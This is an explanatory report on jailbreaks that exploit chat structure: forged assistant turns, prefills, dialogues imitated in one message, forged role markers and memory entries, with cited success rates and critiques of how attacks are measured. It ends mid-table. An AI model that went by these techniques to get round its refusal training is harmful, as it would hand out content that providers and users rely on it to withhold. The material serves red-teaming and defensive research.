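# Do jailbreaks that exploit the structure of a chat work across commercial AI systems?

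## How a chat API carries a conversation

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to produce content that its safety training or its provider's rules would have it refuse. Some jailbreaks depend on a quirk of one model, such as an odd phrasing that its training missed. Others exploit the way nearly all commercial chat models receive a conversation, as a list of messages, some labelled as the user's and some as the assistant's. An attacker may falsify earlier messages, or may hold a real conversation in which the requests move gradually toward forbidden content. Because competing companies use similar lists, an attack made for one company's model might also work on another's.

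### Predicting text without a memory

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, and then on text in the form of conversations. This second stage is why the model tends to answer a question instead of adding more questions. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running open models, explains that a model continues a sequence of tokens whether or not it has had chat training.

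Refusals also come from the later training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers collect human judgements of which answers are better and adjust the model toward the preferred ones, to make it helpful, harmless and honest. The harmlessness part, called refusal training, teaches the model to turn down instructions that could hurt the user or someone else. It uses a finite set of examples, far smaller than the original body of text, so some harmful requests are unlike any of the examples. Like the model's other learned tendencies, refusal varies with the text that comes before.

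The model retains nothing from one request to the next. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, call the continuity of a chat an "illusion", which software creates by resending all the previous messages with each new one. If a user asks for a joke and then asks why it is funny, the model can answer only because the second request includes the joke.

### The conversation record

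A chat API is the programming interface through which software sends messages to a provider's model and receives replies. Before it replies, the model reads the conversation record, which is an ordered list of messages. Each message has a role, a label that identifies the sender. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* uses a knock-knock joke as its example. The first message has the role of user and the content "knock knock." The second has the role of assistant and the content "Who's there?" The third, from the user again, is "Orange." A program sends these three messages over the API, and the model writes the next line, presumably "Orange who?" To continue the joke, the program adds that reply and the user's punchline to the list, then sends all five messages.

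Roles also determine which instructions take priority. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, system messages come from OpenAI and outrank developer messages, which come from whoever built the application. Developer messages outrank user messages. Assistant messages and tool messages (the output of programs the assistant has called) have no authority to instruct the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a revision of the document in August 2026 but mention no change to the roles. Many other interfaces have a single system role for standing instructions. An earlier assistant message can still affect what the model writes next because it is part of the text. The application, not the model, sets the role labels.

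A model can only take in a sequence, so each one comes with a chat template, a formatting rule that turns the list of messages into one sequence of tokens with special markers between the messages. Formats differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One wraps each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while the other opens every message with a marker naming the speaker. Using the wrong markers makes such models perform drastically worse. In the second format, the joke becomes a user marker, the words "knock knock.", an end-of-message marker, an assistant marker, and so on to the end of "Orange." The template then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

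The model therefore receives everything in one stream. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. It compares the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes text that should have been treated as data. In a chat, the marker at the head of an assistant message shows where the message begins and whose it is supposed to be, but doesn't prove who wrote it. The same words yield the same tokens whether the model produced them or a programmer typed them in.

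### Who keeps the record

With a stateless API, the provider keeps nothing between requests, so the client (the program that calls the API) resends the whole conversation each time. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer guide for the Claude models, describes this as the default, and OpenAI describes each text request as "independent and stateless" unless the developer chooses otherwise.

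Alternatively, the provider can store the conversation, so the client sends only the new message and an identifier for what came before. Google does this by default in the newer of its two interfaces to the Gemini models, keeping stored turns for 55 days for paying customers and one day for others, though a client can choose the stateless mode. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default. Anthropic's version is still in beta, and a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request.

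The model reads the earlier messages whether the client or the provider stores them, and OpenAI bills for them as input in both cases. A client that stores the conversation can alter any earlier message before sending it back, but if the provider stores it, the client can only add new messages. However, a provider may let developers start a stored conversation with messages from elsewhere, so the provider's record may contain replies that its model did not write.

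### Assistant messages that the model did not write

False history means assistant messages in the record that the model did not write. Adding them is a documented feature. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", and OpenAI lets developers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages no model generated. On the *Create a conversation* page of its API reference, OpenAI describes messages with the assistant role as "presumed to have been generated by the model", but the label does not prove that they were.

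Developers have good reasons to use this freedom:

- An application may resume a chat from its own database, or move it to a different model, whose record then opens with another model's replies.
- A developer who wants customer emails sorted into categories can write a few invented exchanges in which the assistant gives the right category, and put the real email after them. The model tends to follow the pattern.
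- A conversation can outgrow the amount of text that a model can read at once. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its API, describes a request that summarises the conversation, after which the client sends the summary in place of the messages it covers.

All three give the model a conversation history that differs from what it actually wrote. A provider that banned every such difference would break ordinary software.

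A prefill is text that the client writes at the start of the assistant's current reply and the model then continues. False history sits in earlier, completed turns, while a prefill is the unfinished last message. When the software applies the chat template, it leaves off the marker that would end the assistant's message, so the model's next token continues that message. In an example from Anthropic, the client asks a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant, starts the reply with "The answer is (" and limits the output to one token. The model supplies the letter C. Hugging Face uses a prefill to get JSON, a standard format for structured data, by starting the reply with the first characters of a JSON object. An instruction asking for the format would usually work too, but unlike a prefill, it doesn't guarantee how the reply begins.

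Providers have never agreed on whether to let clients write the start of the model's response, known as a prefill. Anthropic's older models accept a prefill, according to its documentation, which contradicts the April 2025 claim by Peláez-González and colleagues that vendors bar the practice. Anthropic's newer models reject a prefill with an error.

### The model and the product around it

The name "Claude" or "ChatGPT" can refer to a model or to a consumer product, and the two may respond differently to the same words. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, at the start of every conversation, and that Anthropic's updates to that prompt do not apply to the API. The apps also have a memory, which since July 2026 has been a set of categorised entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations (Anthropic, 2026).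 The app supplies this stored text to the model, which otherwise has no information about the user. ChatGPT also shortens conversations that are too long for the model, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives.

A provider can also add filters, separate from the model, that check for unsafe requests or unsafe answers. A refusal by the model and a block by a filter may look the same to the user.

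Someone using a consumer app writes only the user messages, and the provider's software assembles the record, whereas a developer calling a stateless API composes the entire message list. OpenAI notes that the model behind the API cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer, or how its input and output relate to what such a user sees. An attack that succeeds through a model's API therefore does not automatically work in the app of the same name, which may have a different system prompt, other filters and no means of editing the record. Likewise, a refusal in the app does not establish that the model would refuse without the app's system prompt and filters.

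### How a chat produces an image

One or two models may handle a user's request for a picture in a chat. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, image generation is a tool, a program that the assistant can call. The assistant writes a message addressed to the tool, the tool runs, and its result enters the conversation record as a new message with the tool role. The assistant then takes over again. The image generator works from the assistant's message, which may reword the user's request. In the other arrangement, the model outputs the image itself. Google's API can return images this way, alongside text, within a single conversation.

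A provider can intervene at more points in the first arrangement. The assistant may decline to call the tool, the tool may reject the text it receives, and a filter may inspect the finished picture. But in both arrangements, the system receives the request through a conversation record, and earlier turns can influence the output.

### Attempts, successes and judges

NIST classes a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user and acts through the input. The aim is "misuse enablement", which means getting around restrictions that the system's owner has put on its use. NIST adds that the techniques are often common to different kinds of models. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's weights (the numbers set by training). In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the internals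 and can only send inputs and observe outputs. Outsiders usually have only black-box access to a commercial model, but how much that access allows can vary. NIST mentions differences in control over generation settings and in how much detail the system returns. Attackers can also differ in how much control they have over the conversation record.

The standard measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as obtaining the forbidden content. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for refusal phrases, or another language model. Brůna and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash to grade each answer as a hit, a partial hit or a miss, and counted only hits as successes. Before grading, they removed any text the attacker had supplied, so that each model was graded only on what it wrote. One of the researchers also graded 100 answers by hand,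 and 92 of those grades matched the judge's. That is decent agreement, but all 100 answers came from DeepSeek V4 Flash itself, one of the three models under attack, so the check is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on the other two.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a critique of how researchers compare attack success rates, finds that jailbreak studies seldom define success and rarely report the judge's accuracy separately for each target model.

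 The omission can distort a comparison. Suppose that a fraction *a* of attempts truly succeed, that the judge recognises a fraction *t* of the true successes, and that it wrongly counts a fraction *f* of the failures. The reported rate is then

ASR = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

Suppose jailbreaks actually succeed 20% of the time against each of two models, and a judge detects 90% of those successes. If the judge also mistakes 5% of the first model's safe answers for successes and 25% of the second's, perhaps because the second model declines at greater length, the reported success rates are 22% and 38%. The second model looks far weaker only because of the judge's errors.

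The choice of judge can matter even more than that. An answer can contain no refusal phrase and still fail to deliver what the request asked for. In one experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent requests several times without changing them. A check that looked only for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%. For the same answers, the language model Qwen3 gave a rate of 50%, and an informal reading by hand gave 42%.

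Repeated attempts also inflate the reported success rate. If a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. For the same attack on the same model, a study that scores each attempt would report 5%, while one that counts a request as successful if any of its 20 attempts succeeds would report about 64%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that changing the number and arrangement of attempts was enough to reverse the ranking of two attacks.

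## What makes an attack depend on the dialogue interface

An attack depends on the dialogue interface if it needs the separate, labelled messages of the conversation record in order to work. Attackers send plenty of jailbreaks through a chat that would work just as well in a plain text box, such as a story that disguises a forbidden request. Three substitutions help to tell the two kinds apart:

- Keep the model and put the same content into one message.
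- Keep the model and change the interface, for instance from a stateless API to a product with server-held conversations.
- Keep the interface and change the model.

Dependence comes in degrees. Write *s*(*c*, *d*, *m*) for the attack success rate when content *c* reaches model *m* by delivery *d*. For that content and that model, the message structure contributes

*s*(*c*, separate messages, *m*) − *s*(*c*, one message, *m*).

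If the difference is near zero, the attack works because of its wording. A large positive difference means that the role labels or the breaks between turns matter, and a negative one means that splitting up the content makes the attack less effective.

### The same words in one message

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, made this comparison for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text gets an application's model to disregard the developer's instructions. They simulated a shop's chatbot and tried to make it post a malicious link through the company's notification tool. In one version, a forged assistant message carried the misleading instructions and a short user message followed. In the other, a single user message held both. They ran each version ten times on 11 commercial models. Five of the models, under the strictest of three system prompts, gave these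 results:

| Model | Forged assistant message | One user message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 followed the instructions only when they came in a forged message. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also followed them when they came from a user, so forgery added nothing, and GPT-4o mini never followed them. A claim that an attack depends on the interface should therefore name the model. The models tested came out in 2024 and 2025. The instructions were to post a notification, which refusal training doesn't forbid, so the table doesn't show how often a forged message defeats a refusal.

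In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) disguised harmful requests with a word-substitution code, then sent each one either as a single prompt or as the same prompt split across several user messages. Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the single-prompt jailbreaks succeeded 21.0% of the time and the split ones 24.1%.

Despite that apparently negligible difference, the two formats often succeeded with different requests. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 8.3% worked only as a single prompt and 41.7% worked only when divided, so a developer who tested single prompts alone would have missed over two fifths of them. Of the successful attacks on GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single prompt and none worked only when divided. Some attacks failed because the model couldn't decode the request. Among the attacks that a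 model did understand, the success rates were 28.7% for single prompts and 36.1% for divided ones.

Other comparisons disagree about whether attacks work better over several turns or in one. *M2S* (2025) converted multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts and found that many models became more vulnerable. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that success rose with the number of turns, but its single-turn prompts came from a separate generator given the same harmful aims, so the wording changed along with the format. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one model to attack another that could use tools. Its peak success rate on the hardest tasks was 73.1% with one turn and 77.4% with up to three. The attacker's prompts ended up similarly short in both cases, even though the single-turn version had a larger text budget. I would not conclude from these results that conversation is inherently more dangerous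 than a single prompt.

### A different interface or a different model

Attacks that insert false history into a chat depend on the interface in a way that gradual escalation does not. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) describes an attack that inserts an invented assistant reply, and calls products that keep the conversation on their own servers, such as Copilot and ChatGPT, "not susceptible". This follows from their design, since the client cannot write the assistant's reply, but the published results cover models and not those two products.

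Gradual escalation relies on the earlier turns of a chat, as false-history attacks do, but the attacker doesn't need to be able to write the assistant's side, because every turn is genuine. In an experiment that USENIX published, three requests led step by step to a paragraph containing a swearword. When the experimenters left out the first request, compliance with the second fell from nearly 100% to 36.2%.

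A finished product does not always prevent users from forging the chatbot's earlier replies. Kaya and colleagues examined 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website, all of which can run on OpenAI's models. Eight of them, used on about 8,000 sites, had the visitor's browser send the message history with each request and never checked it, so a visitor could forge replies in it. On 300 live sites that used one of these plugins, a plain request for the system prompt succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 55% when a forged assistant message was used. The forged message also contained instructions that the plain request lacked, so labeling it as the assistant's may not account for the whole increase. The plugin's developer fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

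Comparing an attack across two interfaces is most informative when little else differs between them. A model's API and its consumer app make a poor comparison because their system prompts and filters may also differ.

The same attack on the dialogue interface can work on one model and fail on another. In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, the paper behind Microsoft's post, Russinovich and Salem (2025) tried the invented-reply attack on 11 harmful tasks. Two Llama 2 models refused all 11, while two Llama 3.1 models complied with all 11. Anyone who runs these open models controls the entire conversation record, so the attacker could insert an invented reply in every case. Brůna and colleagues found a similar split with prefills, which almost always worked on one model and almost never on another. The interface makes the attack possible, but the model's training largely determines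 whether it succeeds. Even if every model had complied, the shared interface would be only one possible explanation, since models may also share weaknesses.

### Payload and delivery

Brůna and colleagues borrow the distinction between payload and delivery from computer security. The payload is the misleading text, and the delivery is the feature that lets it in, much as the same malware can arrive by email or on a USB stick. A prefill is one delivery method. A system prompt that dictates the form of the answer or a series of examples can have a similar effect. Removing one feature is therefore necessary but not sufficient to prevent the attack.

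*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) formally defines how an attack is delivered. It divides what a model receives into the stored history, outside content such as retrieved documents, and the current prompt. An attack belongs to the part it depends on, meaning that it would fail against every model if nobody could alter that part, even if attackers could still alter the others. Moving a false claim from the stored history into a retrieved document therefore changes the attack's category without changing its words, and a check on the stored history would no longer catch it.

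The condition "against every model" is strict. Claude Haiku 3.5 obeyed the notification instructions when they came from a user, so by this definition the attack does not depend on the stored history, even though a forged message was the only version that worked on Claude Sonnet 4. Measuring the difference separately for each model captures this variation between models.

Text that passes for the model's own may not need an assistant label either. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) invented reasoning in the style of the target model's private reasoning and put it in an ordinary user message, which any chat product accepts. Plain harmful requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time on the six models tested. The invented reasoning succeeded 17% to 52% of the time on the GPT-5 family and more than 80% of the time on the other three.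 Rephrasing the reasoning to remove the model's style, while keeping the argument, cut average success from 61% to 10%.

### Hard cases

An attacker can write many invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and put the real request at the end. Peláez-González and colleagues group this with attacks that exploit a model's ability to learn from examples in its input. If all the exchanges are inside one user message, the attacker doesn't need to edit the conversation history, so the attack can be sent even when the server stores that history. Sending them as separate messages, with the invented replies labeled as the assistant's, does require control of the history because it falsifies what the assistant said.

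Formatting a single message as a dialogue may still help an attack. *Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024), which splits a harmful question into fragments, compared sending them over real turns with two single-message versions. Putting all the fragments into one message lowered the success rate. Formatting that message as a dialogue, with typical model replies from earlier runs, worked better than the plain version.

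Role-play in a single prompt needs no earlier turns, because the prompt contains the whole fiction, but it can become part of an attack that does need them. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) reports that role-play that failed to jailbreak the tested models on its own led them to produce harmful content when it came in the last turn of a longer dialogue.

Text that imitates a model's template markers falls between the categories. The attacker has no access to the message list but writes text that looks like a boundary between messages, for example in a web page that the model will read. *ChatInject* (2025) built such text from the role markers of particular models. Giovanny and colleagues cite a rise in the success rate from 5.18% to 32.05% when attackers forged role markers in a tool's output. Such an attack depends on the chat format and on software that lets the markers through, but not on the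 client being able to edit earlier turns.

Giovanny and colleagues describe the attack as transferring between closed models, which is surprising if those models use different markers. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion offers a possible reason. They trained a classifier to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigned to each token. In one test conversation, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with the markers removed and 85% with everything marked as user text. If models rely this much on style to assign roles, an imitation may not need exactly the right markers.

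An attack can also be delivered through the assistant's long-term memory. A misleading memory entry can persist after the user starts a new chat, whereas false history disappears with the conversation that contained it. Turning memory off while keeping everything else the same would show whether an attack depends on it. *ContextLure* (2026) studies another variation, in which the attacker reads a user's ordinary past exchanges with an assistant, without editing them, and uses them to tailor one malicious passage in an email, web page or tool response.

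### The argument for generalisation

The case for expecting one such attack to work on every vendor's system rests on four premises:

1. Vendors expose equivalent conversation records.
2. The attack needs nothing except control of the record.
3. Models trust the earlier turns.
4. Nothing else in the deployment intervenes.

The attack works on any system for which all four premises hold, and fails if even one does not. Even if each premise held for 90% of systems, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 66% (0.9⁴).

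The first premise is roughly true of stateless APIs if the attack uses only user and assistant messages. It is less true of other roles. Kaya and colleagues could insert extra system messages partway through a conversation with OpenAI's models, but Anthropic's and Google's accepted only one, at the start. Vendors also differ on prefills, and many products don't let the client write the assistant's messages. A harmless way to test any given interface is to add an earlier assistant message that mentions an invented name, then ask the model what name it mentioned.

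Russinovich and Salem provide the best support for the second premise. Their attack used no optimisation and succeeded on the first attempt for most tasks, although they allowed up to five. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that the success of attacks over genuine turns also depends on how the attacker uses the model's replies, when to retry or change direction, and how many turns the experimenter allows, so a higher success rate may simply reflect a larger search. Kaya and colleagues' injections were simple, but even they wrote five variants for each goal and kept the one that worked best on a subset of the models. A stricter test would send one fixed list of messages, once, to models that were not used to choose it. That is possible with a false history, but gradual escalation has to adapt to the model's replies.

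In the third premise, "trust" means that a model continues from an earlier assistant message as if it had written it. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues, 2026) tested this by presenting the same false factual claims as coming from different sources. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted the falsehood in 0.1% of responses when it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, 68.2% when it appeared as a retrieved document, and 94.0% when the model was instructed to accept it. GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted a falsehood in 500 conversations. Gemini was thus least likely to adopt a falsehood from an earlier assistant turn, which is evidence against the view that models trust their own past words most. But the models had already learned the correct facts, and the test did not involve requests they would refuse, so the result may not apply to jailbreaks.

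Some models can also recognise that a message is not theirs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's stable preferences, such as a preference for independent video games over blockbusters. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the method, with no false positives. After an invented earlier turn, it returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases without identifying the turn as foreign. So the premise holds for some models and some content. Researchers could test it for jailbreaks by giving each model the same harmful request and the same earlier text, labelled once as the assistant's and once as the user's.

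The fourth premise is the hardest to defend for a finished product. Microsoft notes that filters on inputs and outputs can stop an attack that the model would not. A developer's system prompt can also help in some cases. In Kaya and colleagues' simulations, a forged assistant message made the shop's chatbot write computer code in 59% of trials under a lax system prompt, 38% under a stricter one and 15% under one that explicitly banned coding. The same three prompts did not protect the notification tool, where the attack's success rate rose from 48% to 67% and then 71% as the prompts became stricter. Testing this premise requires the deployed system and a record of which component stopped each attempt.

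## Attacks that falsify the conversation's history

An attacker can attribute words to a model in three ways. A false earlier turn is an invented assistant message in the conversation record. A false start is a prefill used as an attack. An imitated dialogue is a single user message in which the attacker writes both sides of a conversation.

False turns and false starts need an interface that lets the client write the assistant's side of the conversation. A user can type an imitated dialogue into any chat product, but its success may depend on how closely it copies one particular model's chat template.

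### Why a model acts on words it never wrote

Write *x* for the request and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply. Normally the model draws its first token from the probabilities P(*y*₁ | *x*). If an attacker fixes the first *k* tokens, the model's first free choice comes from

P(*y*ₖ₊₁ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ).

This expression does not depend on who chose the earlier tokens. Suppose a model would open its reply with a refusal 99 times in 100. Once an attacker has written an opening that agrees to help, the model refuses only if it changes course partway through the answer.

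A false start can get a model to answer a request even when the model's internal activity indicates that the request is harmful. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied false starts on four small open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. On one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short agreeable opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon also trained a classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's internal activity at the end of the request. The requests that the model answered after a false start scored 0.975 on average, where 1 means harmful. Harmful requests sent without the false start, which the model refused, scored 0.966, and harmless requests scored 0.055. The false start can't change these scores, because the model processes the request first. But the high scores on answered requests mean that the model wasn't complying only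 with requests it had misjudged as harmless.

Kwon then tested where refusal fails by artificially adding the harm signal back at different points in the reply. Adding it throughout the first half brought refusals back to 42%, about the same as adding it to the whole reply (41%). Adding it to the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. In another experiment, Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from drawing on the false start, which raised refusals by 21 percentage points.

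The most informative result came from a model with no safety training, and so no trained refusal for an attack to suppress. Cutting the link to the false start reduced harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while an equally large cut elsewhere left them at 64%. So a false start seems to work mostly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text, rather than by disabling refusal specifically. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, although Kwon also found that a false start reduced refusals from 100% to 15% on a heavily safety-trained model with 14 billion weights.

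In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) measured how strongly the model's internal state at each token of the reply pointed toward refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and toward words about harm, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both signals weakened as the false start went on. By its end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harm signal remained above that level. When the researchers raised the refusal signal again during the reply, attack success fell substantially in several families of open models. This is better evidence than the measurements alone because it suggests that the weakening refusal signal helps cause the compliance.

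This explanation fits false starts best. After a false earlier turn, the model still generates the first word of its reply and can refuse as usual, so something else must make a refusal less likely. Researchers usually propose that models learn to stay consistent with what the assistant has already said, but the evidence for that is more mixed.

### False starts on three commercial models

Brůna and colleagues published a controlled test of false starts in September 2026. They sent 100 harmful requests to each of three models that reason in writing before they answer. The requests came from AdvBench, a standard research collection. The reply had either no false start, one general opening used for every request, or an opening tailored to the request. For each of these, the researchers either added false reasoning that planned a harmful answer or left it out. That makes six conditions and 1,800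 test cases, with these attack success rates:

| False start | False reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| General | No | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Tailored | No | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| None | Yes | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| General | Yes | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Tailored | Yes | 97% | 76% | 0% |

The first row is the control. All three models refused nearly every plain request, so the high rates in the rows below come from the added text and not from a general tendency to answer.

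The success rate leaves out answers that began to comply and then stopped. With the general opening and no false reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave these partial answers in 22% of cases, more often than it complied fully. In one case with a tailored opening, it started to explain how to make counterfeit goods, then called this a terrible idea and stopped. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave partial answers in up to 8% of cases.

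False reasoning had almost no effect alone, but on Gemini and DeepSeek it added 14 to 46 percentage points when a false start followed it. Brůna and colleagues attribute this to where each text ends. The false reasoning ends with a complete sentence, so many continuations are plausible, including the refusals the model learned in safety training. The false start breaks off mid-sentence, and nearly every natural way to finish that sentence is compliant.

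The explanation fits the table, but the researchers did not measure next-token probabilities, so it remains a hypothesis. Style could also matter, because an older model, Wizard-Vicuna-30B, wrote all the false reasoning, with no attempt to imitate the target models. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues described earlier, invented reasoning worked without a false start, even from inside a user message, but it copied the target's style and lost most of its effect when rephrased. The two studies also tested different models. Brůna and colleagues' result therefore shows only that this false reasoning had no effect on the three models they tested.

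The models were also tested under different conditions, which complicates the comparison. Only DeepSeek's interface let the researchers write into the model's reasoning. For the other two, they put text that looked like reasoning at the start of the visible answer. Google's adjustable safety filter was off during the tests, as it is by default for this family of models, while Anthropic does not let clients disable its safeguards. Some of the gap between Gemini and Claude may therefore come from the safeguards around the models rather than the models themselves. Still, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted prefills and almost never complied, which shows that a provider can offer them without this weakness.

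Safety training does not reliably produce such resistance. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) took a training method designed for jailbreaks in the user's prompt and tested it against false starts of 5 to 25 tokens. Average attack success across five open models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but on Llama 3 8B it was still between 83.5% and 87.5%, depending on the length of the false start.

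### False earlier turns

The best-known attack with a false earlier turn is the invented-reply attack mentioned earlier, which Russinovich and Salem published in March 2025 as the Context Compliance Attack. The attacker invents an assistant reply that discusses a sensitive subject and offers to say more. The attacker's last message then only has to accept the offer, so the harmful request appears to be the assistant's own suggestion.

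Russinovich and Salem tried the attack on 18 models, with 11 tasks that ranged from a rant full of swearing to instructions for making weapons and drugs. Sixteen of the models completed at least some of the tasks. The two Llama 2 models, which were among the oldest, completed none. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted better than most, but o1 still completed 6 tasks and o3-mini completed 8.

A task counted as a success if any of its five trials succeeded. Under this generous rule, a task with an independent 20% chance of success per trial would count as a success 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Most tasks succeeded on the first trial, so the rule probably didn't inflate the results very much. Manual checks of the outputs also remove some of the doubt about automatic judges.

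A bigger problem is that they report no control, meaning how often the same models would have completed the same tasks without the invented reply. The models would probably have rarely given drug synthesis instructions. But another task asked for a story in which one character cuts another with a knife, and many models write such scenes when asked. Without a control, it is unclear how much of the success in each task came from the false turn. The tested models were also all released by early 2025 and now have successors. Microsoft recommends that providers sign the conversation record or keep it on their own servers, which would stop this attack however the model was trained.

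In the same month, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the Dialogue Injection Attack, which also fabricates dialogue history to make a jailbreak more likely to succeed.

#### Histories taken from a weaker model

An attacker can use another model's real answers instead of inventing the assistant's words. In *CHASE*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) first held conversations with Qwen1.5-72B, which they had found easy to jailbreak. They kept the conversations in which it gave harmful answers and sent them to other models as if those models had taken part in them. They then used a fixed message to press the target model for more detail.

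Unlike Russinovich and Salem, they also tested plain requests as a control. Across seven target models, these requests, taken from AdvBench, succeeded at most 1.3% of the time. With the borrowed histories, success ranged from 81.0% on Llama 3.2 3B to 98.3% on GPT-3.5, and reached 95.2% on GPT-4o. They also judged success more strictly than usual, counting an answer only if GPT-4, a specialised classifier and at least three of five human experts all judged it harmful. However, they tried up to six histories per request, moving on to the next when one failed, and needed two to three queries on average.

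Hao and colleagues attribute the success to consistency, because a refusal would clash with the answers that the model appears to have given already. In a follow-up experiment that complicates this explanation, they replaced their histories with ones produced by two other jailbreak methods and kept the second stage the same. Success on AdvBench fell to about 20% with one method and to between 30% and 64% with the other. They noticed that the replacement histories were more obviously harmful. If consistency were all that mattered, an openly harmful history should work at least as well as a subtle one, because it commits the assistant more clearly. It seems that models also assess the earlier turns for harm, and that the attack needs a history mild enough to pass. The experiment also makes it unlikely that the closing message caused most of the success, since it was present throughout.

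The success rates may overstate how useful the histories are to an attacker, who already has a harmful answer from the weaker model. The stronger target model's answers were not copies of the histories, but GPT-4 rated them only 0.06 to 0.39 points more harmful, on a scale from 1 to 5.

A one-sentence warning reduced the attack's success more than a separate safety classifier did. When the researchers began each user message by telling the model to refuse harmful questions, including any that came through the conversation history, the success rate on AdvBench fell to between 3.8% and 15.4%. With the classifier, it was 68.5% or more. Hao and colleagues argue that commercial providers seldom use such warnings because they make models less useful, but in their own tests the warning lowered the score for appropriate compliance and refusal by only 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. A stronger reason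 to doubt the warning is that they didn't adapt the attack to it, as a real attacker might.

#### Newer models

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) used an automated search to produce false dialogues that worked on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers then sent the 40 dialogues with the highest harm score, unchanged, to five commercial models. The table shows how many scored at least 4 out of 5 for harm, which means nearly complete instructions or worse, and how many scored 5.

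| Model | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | 28 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

False turns therefore continued to work after the models of early 2025. The differences between providers resemble those that Brůna and colleagues found with false starts, and the Claude models were again the most resistant. Claude's resistance appears to be recent, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed most of Russinovich and Salem's tasks. The attacks differ, so this comparison over time is only rough.

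The exact percentages may be unreliable. The judge was gpt-oss-120B, the model that the search had attacked, and no human checked its scores. The commercial models also received no plain requests for comparison. The sample was small, at 40 dialogues, and the results for the two Claude models differed by only one dialogue.

### Dialogues imitated inside a user message

When a client sends a false turn through the API, the provider's software adds the correct role markers, so the attacker doesn't need to know them. Someone who writes a dialogue inside a user message must supply the markers or omit them. The chat templates of open models, which contain the markers, are public. Hao and colleagues describe an earlier method that relied on guessing the markers for closed models. A guess that works for one model may be meaningless text to another, and a provider can strip out or neutralise its own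 markers when they appear in a user's message.

*ContextualJailbreak* compared real message boundaries with plain text on four open models. The researchers sent the last request alone, then the whole false dialogue as one user message, and then the same dialogue as separate messages with role labels. The average success rates, by the same 0-to-5 scale, were:

| Format | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
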